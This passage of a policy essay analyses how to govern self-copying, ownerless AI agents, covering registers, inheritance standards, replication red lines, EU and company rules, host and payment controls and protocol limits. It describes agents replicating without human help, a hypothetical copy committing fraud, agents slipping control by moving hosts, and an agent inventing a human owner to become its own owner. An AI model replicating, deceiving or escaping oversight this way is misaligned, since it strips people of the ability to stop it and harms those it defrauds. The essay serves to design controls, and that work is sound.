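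An unregistered copy would escape all these rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that its system cannot stop people or agents from copying an open-weight model onto computers outside it. The system would instead rely on banks, hosts and other businesses refusing to deal with the copy. The rules could also make the responsible person liable for unregistered copies and require registered agents to report any they encounter. The paper argues for registration from the start, since each agent released without it adds to the number outside the system. Early registration seems right, but nobody has shown that the system works, and the paper lists empirical testing among its open questions.

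*Law at the Speed of AI* contrasts this with a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, which has three tiers of registration. The highest requires a bond, which is money set aside in case the agent causes harm. Werbach's plan penalizes breaches after they happen, whereas the other system tries to block them beforehand. The two would work well together, because software checks will miss some frauds and a bond gives the victim something to collect. But a bond of 1,000 euros would have covered only an eighth of the shopkeeper's loss.

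The EU's AI Act also provides for a register, but the register lists only high-risk systems and their providers and does not control what a registered system does.

### Agents that outlive their owners

A register is less useful once the person named in it is gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls an agent "feral" when it no longer has an owner. The owner may have died or lost the key that controls the agent, or may have been a DAO whose members stopped voting. The blockchain doesn't record the change, so the agent keeps working and paying its bills. If its money runs out, it stops, but anyone can revive it by sending more, even decades later. With nobody to correct it, its behaviour may drift towards whatever keeps it funded.

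The paper's answer is a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a death registry reports the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent becomes common property.

The researchers then looked for ways to abuse their own standard. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents, or hide her death so that whoever held her keys kept the income. An automatic transfer could also give someone a reason to kill the owner. Ordinary inheritance creates the same temptation, but a court can stop a murderer from inheriting, which is harder once software has completed the transfer. More witnesses and waiting periods would reduce these dangers, but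 each brings back the kind of institution the blockchain was supposed to replace. In the last scenario, the agent invents a human owner, obtains false proof that this person exists and names the person as heir, so that the agent in effect becomes its own owner.

The researchers played out these attacks in conversation with language models, so the exercise shows what might go wrong but not how likely it is. The researchers also acknowledge that only agents whose makers adopted the standard would follow it.

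A simpler rule would be for registration to lapse unless the owner renewed it in person every year. A dead owner's agent would then lose its certificate within twelve months, without anyone having to report or prove the death. Some useful agents would lapse because their owners forgot to renew, but the owners could register them again. Heirs could take over an agent or ignore it, which matters because *Agent Inheritance Protocol* leaves open what would happen to an agent that nobody accepts. The rule would not stop a feral agent from running, but neither would transferring it to an heir who has no off switch.

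### What NIST and Singapore have done

Official bodies have not gone nearly this far. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked questions, including how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to link its actions to a human's authorisation. They limited the first project to agents used within organisations and postponed the problem of outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the shopkeeper's "wholesaler".

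In its August post, NIST argued that each agent needs its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. People often share their passwords with agents instead, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. NIST expects consumers to keep doing this unless the secure method is also easy.

On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles that also cover consumer agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that agents should be traceable to whoever launched them, have temporary and revocable access, and leave a record they cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every principle. The project is meant to produce a voluntary, practical guide for organisations.

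Singapore's government released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable, install technical controls and help users act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework* quotes its principle that "human responsibility continues to apply" when agents act autonomously. Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* notes that the framework is voluntary.

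Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for the agent itself, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She said consumer protection law still applied. A voluntary framework would not have restrained Heron.

Singapore may go further. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a member of parliament raised the idea of a national digital identity infrastructure in November, and that the government said it was working on safeguards and standards for agents.

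### Who has to refuse

A register restrains an agent only if other people refuse to deal with unregistered ones. If 90 percent of shops refuse, an unregistered agent loses most of its possible customers. But an agent needs only one host, so if 99 out of 100 hosting companies refuse it, it may just use the last one. A worm that runs on stolen computing power doesn't need anyone's consent.

Businesses also have to recognise an agent before they can refuse it. Heron's copy claimed to be a human wholesaler, and NIST says businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a person whose login it is using. The most reliable remedy is to ask everyone for proof of identity, which is why Ball's scheme needs identifiers for people too. Millions of people would then have to identify themselves so that businesses could catch a much smaller number of agents. That burden is easier to justify for renting servers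 or opening a payment account than for reading a website or posting a comment.

### Stolen and borrowed identities

A thief who copies an agent's private key can pass every check. Short-lived certificates limit how long the thief can use it, and special hardware can make the key harder to copy. The law should also let the registered owner show that someone stole the key. Otherwise, the owner might be held liable for crimes the thief commits with it. Bank cards are a reasonable model, since a cardholder who promptly reports a theft usually owes little or nothing for what the thief spends afterwards.

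Lending is harder to prevent because the registered owner cooperates. Heron could pay a stranger 200 euros to register the agent in his own name, as people already pay others to pose as company directors. The shopkeeper would then trace the agent to a man who had no money and knew nothing about coffee machines. The register would still help, because an investigator could ask him who had paid him. A bond of 1,000 euros per agent would also make lending expensive on a large scale, since registering 1,000 agents would tie up a million euros.

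Ball's protection for anonymous speech makes it harder to trace people who lend an agent their proof of humanity. If a website's operators know only that some human is responsible for an account, they cannot tell who lent the proof. The system could limit the damage by allowing each person only one proof per website, so that a borrowed proof gave an agent one account instead of thousands.

### What a register can show about goals

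A register entry in Heron's name, like the record of who owns an A-corp, would help the shopkeeper find someone to sue, but it would not explain why the grandchild of Heron's agent turned to fraud.

A register that records parents and copies could provide better evidence about the source of misconduct than a list of owners. Suppose 1,000 registered agents use the same model and ten of them commit fraud. If nine of the ten belong to a group of 50 copies with the same parent, the fraud rate is 18 percent in that group and about 0.1 percent elsewhere. The model is then unlikely to be the whole explanation, and investigators should examine what the parent passed on. If the frauds were spread evenly among groups of copies but were rare among agents using other models, investigators would have more reason to suspect the model, and the case for Ball's family-wide penalty would be stronger.

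For this to work, each entry would have to record the agent's model and the instructions it started with. If owners objected that their instructions were trade secrets, the registrar could instead store a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. If a court later ordered an owner to produce the instructions, it could use the code to check whether anyone had changed them. In Heron's case, the investigators might find that the second-generation agent had told its copy to take payment in advance and worry about delivery later. A language model wrote that instruction, and the investigators would still have to decide how much of it came from Heron's instruction to "keep earning".

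## Limits on replication and control through computing and payment systems

The shopkeeper would already have lost her money by the time anyone could examine that instruction. A limit on copying could have prevented the loss by stopping Heron's agent from making the copy that cheated her. Such a limit can be a prohibition, which somebody has to obey, or a barrier in the computing and payment systems that agents use.

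### Red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the resulting statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

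This wording forbids an ability, even if the system never uses it. The agents in Palisade's tests had human approval but copied themselves without human help, so on a literal reading some open-weight models already have the forbidden ability. It would also be hard to remove, because copying a model is mostly installation work, and a model that can install software for a customer can often install another copy of itself.

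The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call does not mention replication, but the campaign's website gives as an example a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is slightly looser than the Beijing line because it requires human permission but not human help. The organisers say they do not endorse any particular line. As of December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement the organisers wanted.

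Another example on the website would prohibit systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing meaningful control. This rule suits ownerless agents better, because it would cover Heron's agent even if the agent had never copied itself, and it would still allow a company to run a thousand copies of an agent that it can switch off.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) takes a third approach and says that nobody should design AI systems so that they can self-replicate. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration's backers include the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. A rule about design is easier to apply than a rule about ability, because a judge can look at what the developer built. The design rule would clearly cover Automaton, which has copying as a feature, but it might not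 cover a general-purpose model that learned the necessary skills in training.

None of these texts has legal force. The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register powerful models and large training runs, and to let companies sell abroad only if an international audit had approved their home country's rules. They also wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a later version, in which developers would have to satisfy their own national authorities. Such proof is difficult because a model that never copies itself in 1,000 tests may still do so in an untested situation.

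The scientists' priorities may also have shifted. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a statement that focuses on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. It mentions loss of control as one of the challenges ahead.

### What the EU and the companies require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists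 self-replication as one possible source.

The code does not ban self-replication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a company decides whether to develop or release a model by judging whether the risks are acceptable. A model that can copy itself could pass if the company had good reason to think it would not do so, or could not get far. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that companies must consider a model's tendencies and access as well as its capabilities. This test is more practical than the Beijing line.

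ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that companies must go through this process before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they must send a safety report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as such a breach.

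Companies can comply with the EU Artificial Intelligence Act without signing its Code of Practice, and Meta declined to sign. But according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

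The duties also cover few companies. The code's drafters put the number at roughly five to fifteen in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. The Act presumes that the duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its earlier Qwen3 models. The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs therefore probably falls below the threshold, although the Commission can extend the duties to a smaller model.

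Companies also have their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that in August 2024 the policies it studied set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as autonomous replication, and committed companies to stronger safeguards for models that approached them. Some companies then made replication less prominent. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a broader checkpoint for autonomous work. In April 2025 OpenAI listed replication as a subject for further research, outside the group of dangers it formally tracks. These changes have some justification, since METR also thought general autonomy was more important to measure, but companies can rewrite their policies again whenever they like.

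| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Nobody | A system's ability to copy itself | Nobody yet; it proposes national regulators and international audits |
| Global Call | Nobody | Whatever governments agree | Nobody yet; it proposes a treaty, national regulators and a verification body |
| EU code | Signatories, though the Act binds other large developers too | A major decision, such as a release | The European Commission |
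| Company policies | The company that wrote the policy | A model nearing a dangerous level of ability | Mainly the company |

California has slightly strengthened the limit in the last row. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Neither this law nor the EU code would have applied to Heron, because Heron didn't train a model.

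### Watching who buys computing

Heron's agent had to rent a server for each copy. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest shaping the environment in which agents operate, for instance by watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases. A hosting company might notice a customer that rents a server, moves a program onto it, pays from a new wallet and, a few days later, has a second server that does exactly the same.

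Ordinary businesses also rent servers automatically, so the company would mistake some of them for self-copying agents. Suppose 100 of its million customers are such agents, and its software detects 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 other customers. Only 8 percent of the roughly 1,090 alerts would concern an agent. Deleting every flagged account would be reckless. It would be much more reasonable to ask each flagged customer to show that a person is responsible for the account, which most could do in a few minutes.

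Making new accounts harder to open can discourage copying before anyone has to investigate. The agent that earns $1 a day and pays $10 for a copy can afford one every ten days. If each new account also required a $100 deposit, refundable after a year, the agent would need 110 days. Its population would then grow by about 0.9 percent a day instead of 10 percent, so removing a little over 1 percent of the copies each day would make it shrink. Honest businesses would get their deposits back, but poor customers would struggle more to pay them. The deposit would have to rise with the number of servers on an account, or the agent would put all its copies on one account.

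Qu and colleagues also mention puzzles meant to tell people from machines. These are a weaker barrier because models keep getting better at them and agents can already hire people through websites such as RentaHuman.

### Duties on hosts and payment services

Voluntary monitoring will be patchy, since a host that monitors carefully bears the cost and loses customers to hosts that don't. A law could require every host to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing and to suspend an account after a credible report of fraud. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but it does not appear to have made the rule final. Such a rule would have less effect on small agents, because one that needs only a single graphics processor is hard to tell apart from an ordinary small customer, such as a student.

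Payments offer another point of control. No authority can disable a cryptocurrency wallet, as Qu and colleagues stress, but many agents use tokens that a company keeps equal in value to a dollar, and the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze those tokens in a particular wallet. If Heron's copy kept the shopkeeper's 8,000 euros in such tokens, a court could ask the issuer to freeze them. If the copy had exchanged them for ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, the court could not do this, because ether has no issuer.

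Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money are another point of control. EU law requires them to identify their customers and, when a customer sends more than 1,000 euros to a private wallet, to assess whether the customer controls that wallet. An agent can avoid exchanges by spending the cryptocurrency it earns directly. But a host that accepts cryptocurrency usually must pay salaries and electricity bills in ordinary money, so its bank or exchange could insist that it check its customers.

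Freezing funds is also easy to abuse. A competitor could report an honest customer, and a government could freeze the funds of political opponents. An emergency freeze should therefore last only a few days unless a court extends it.

### Six layers of control

All these duties fall on a company that somebody can find. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong argue that there may be no such company, because control over an AI system can disperse at six layers.

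| Layer | Control is concentrated | Control is dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One company keeps the weights private | Altered copies circulate freely |
| Training | One company's computers | Strangers' computers, working together online |
| Computing | A large cloud company | Home computers, or a market where anyone can rent out hardware |
| Harness | The provider sets the instructions and limits | Anyone can alter them, and so may the agent |
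| Identity | A verified person | Nobody traceable |
| Ownership | One person or company can stop the agent | Nobody can override it |

Hu and Rong cite Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over the public internet. They also mention what another researcher calls the "No-Off Problem", that no single participant can halt a model trained this way. A compressed model with 27 billion parameters can run on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer that no cloud company supervises.

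An agent can escape control without being fully independent at every layer. For instance, if a cloud company suspends an agent whose model and harness are public, the agent may be able to move to another host. But some layers matter more than others. An agent with an anonymous owner and an altered harness still stops if it runs only on one company's servers and that company deletes it.

Hu and Rong then list four things a rule needs if it works by telling somebody what to do: a person or organisation to address, a way to detect violations, an authority with jurisdiction, and someone who can obey and thereby change what the system does. Heron's case could lack all four. Nobody knows who he is, a sealed processor could hide what his agent is doing, its copies could run in several countries, and he could not stop them even if he wanted to. Rules that apply before release have the same weakness,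 because a safety assessment also needs a developer who agrees to do one.

Hu and Rong explain well why ordering Heron to stop his agent would be useless, but they go too far when they call it a category error to govern decentralised AI by addressing people. A law against releasing such an agent might have deterred Heron before he gave up control. Afterwards, other people could still obey orders, including hosts, token issuers and the makers of sealed processors.

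### Writing limits into protocols

Hu and Rong instead propose putting the limit into a protocol, the technical rules that computers follow when they deal with one another. Such a limit would work like a central motorway barrier, which stops a car whatever the driver intends, rather than a speed limit, which drivers can choose to ignore. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Searle between rules that regulate an activity and rules that create it. A rule against distracting your opponent regulates chess, while the rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what makes the game chess. A program can enforce the bishop rule by rejecting any other move.

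They give two examples, both draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up registers of agents' identities, reputations and checked work, and an unregistered agent cannot be found or build a reputation there. Under ERC-8183, a smart contract holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job.

The second standard could have saved the shopkeeper's money. She would have paid 8,000 euros into the contract, which would have returned the money when the coffee machines did not arrive. Nobody would have had to find Heron or understand why his agent's copy turned to fraud. But the evaluator would have to be honest, since an accomplice could confirm a delivery that never happened. The copy could also insist on being paid another way. A card payment would have given her similar protection.

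A protocol could also limit copying. A network that rents out sealed processors could refuse to start any agent without a signed approval from a person. That would make the human approval demanded by the Beijing scientists a technical requirement, at least on that network. Hu and Rong acknowledge that their two examples are immature and govern only the agents that use them, and that agents can move to a more permissive blockchain.

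### Who would have the authority?

Someone has to decide what a protocol forbids, and Hu and Rong argue that this power needs to meet four conditions. Suppose, for example, that a computing network lets each agent make at most ten copies of itself.

Legitimacy requires that the people who set the limit have a proper claim to do so. Contestability means that others can challenge and change the limit, for example if a hospital has a good reason to run eleven copies. Transparency requires the network to explain the limit and the reasons for it in language ordinary people can read, as well as publish the code. Non-domination means that nobody can use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others, for example by exempting their own agents.

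The conditions can conflict with the purpose of the limit. Nobody can correct a mistake in a protocol that can't be altered, but if a committee can alter it, an attacker or a wealthy company may try to gain control of the committee. Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures, as well as clauses that make a rule expire unless people renew it. Expiry seems particularly suitable here because a limit of ten copies might be sensible in 2027 but absurd in 2030.

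None of the likely rule-makers is ideal. Token holders can vote, but richer holders have more votes, and people without tokens have none, even if an agent harms them. A blockchain's developers understand the system, but the public did not choose them. The few companies that make sealed processors could impose a limit almost everywhere, and that power is a reason to worry about letting them decide.

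An elected legislature has the best claim to set these limits, because it represents people who never use the network and has procedures for reversing its decisions. It could require a person's approval for copying and leave engineers to work out how to check. But its authority ends at the border, and a protocol may operate in every country. A limit that one country wrote into the world's computing would bind people who had no vote on it. Only an agreement among many governments would give a worldwide limit good authority, and this is roughly what the Global Call proposes. Until then, each legislature can regulate the hosts and manufacturers that do business in its territory.

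### Would a ban make things worse?

Dean Ball accepts that the cost of running a model limits copying, and says this is the only limit intrinsic to AI. But he argues in Hyperdimensional that banning all self-sovereign agents would probably be a mistake, because agents that could have earned money legally would lose access to the legal economy and turn to crime. He compares this to the war on drugs, which in his view made the drug trade more harmful.

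Whether Ball is right depends on how many agents a ban would prevent. Suppose that without a ban people would release 1,000 agents, 100 of which would commit crimes, and that under a ban every agent still released would have to commit crimes. The ban would then reduce the number of criminal agents only if it prevented more than 900 releases. If 500 of the agents would have committed crimes without a ban, it would need to prevent more than 500. Nobody knows the real proportions, and Ball says he is highly uncertain about them.

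Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents, which is some evidence that a ban would not stop everyone. Qu and colleagues likewise expect regulation to deter law-abiding developers more than malicious or anonymous ones. If so, a ban would reduce the number of agents, but a larger share of those remaining would come from malicious or anonymous developers.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a ban on ownerless agents would leave much less unmet demand for criminals to supply. Drug bans create a black market because many people want drugs in particular. Few customers want an agent specifically because it has no owner, and a supervised agent could do the same job. Agents with access to honest work may also still turn to crime. Ball himself expects crime to pay well and ordinary online work to pay agents barely enough to survive.

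The main argument for preventing ownerless agents is that lawmakers who permit them may be unable to remove them if they later regret the decision. A legislature that forbids such agents can still permit them later if they turn out to be useful and easy to control. Even someone who thinks most of them would be harmless therefore has reason to be strict at the start.

The two positions are compatible if the law has separate rules for releasing an agent and for handling one that is already running. It could punish a person who releases a self-copying agent without a reliable way to stop it, and require a person's approval before any supervised agent copies itself. Ball says that deliberate release may one day be a crime. If an ownerless agent appeared anyway, the authorities could let it keep trading under restrictions as long as it obeyed the law and made no copies. Letting it trade would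 give a few releasers what they wanted, so the penalty for release would have to outweigh that benefit.

### Private hardware and foreign countries

The company or person that deploys an agent can apply only some of these measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share rules, or agents operate in public with no central authority. As agents move from the first to the last, the means of control pass from the deployer to shared institutions.

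Reid and colleagues include replicating agent populations among the failures they want to prevent. But their framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in each interaction, so it barely covers a population of ownerless copies. If the shopkeeper had used a purchasing agent, she could have forbidden it to pay in advance, but she could not have stopped the copy from approaching another shop.

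Some measures fail when an agent runs on private hardware, and others when it crosses a border.

| Measure | On private hardware | In another country |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty on red lines | Works only if inspectors can find the hardware | Fails in countries that do not join |
| EU duties on developers | Reach the developer but not the copy | Reach foreign developers that sell in the EU |
| Company policies | Fail once the weights are public | Apply wherever the company works, if it keeps to them |
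| Monitoring by hosts | Fails, because there is no host | Fails if local hosts do not take part |
| Payment controls | Help only if the agent needs money | Fail if local services do not cooperate |
| Limits in a protocol | Fail if the machine does not use the protocol | Still apply to agents that use it |

One uncooperative country can undo a lot of work elsewhere. If a single copy reaches a country where nobody removes it, and the number of copies there grows by 10 percent a day, there will be about 300 after two months. Hu and Rong note that Bitcoin miners moved abroad when China banned mining in 2021. Agents could move faster, since they have no machinery to ship. To prevent this, governments can use the market-access condition that the Beijing scientists proposed and bar their own companies from buying from or connecting to hosts that ignore reports of fraud.

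Private hardware is harder to regulate in advance but easier to seize. A home computer has an owner, an address and an internet connection, so once investigators trace an agent to it, a court can order the owner to switch the computer off. If the agent has hijacked the computer, the owner will usually be glad to remove the agent. It is difficult to find thousands of hijacked machines faster than the agent takes over new ones. Makers of cheap connected devices could help more than any treaty by fixing the weaknesses that let an agent in.
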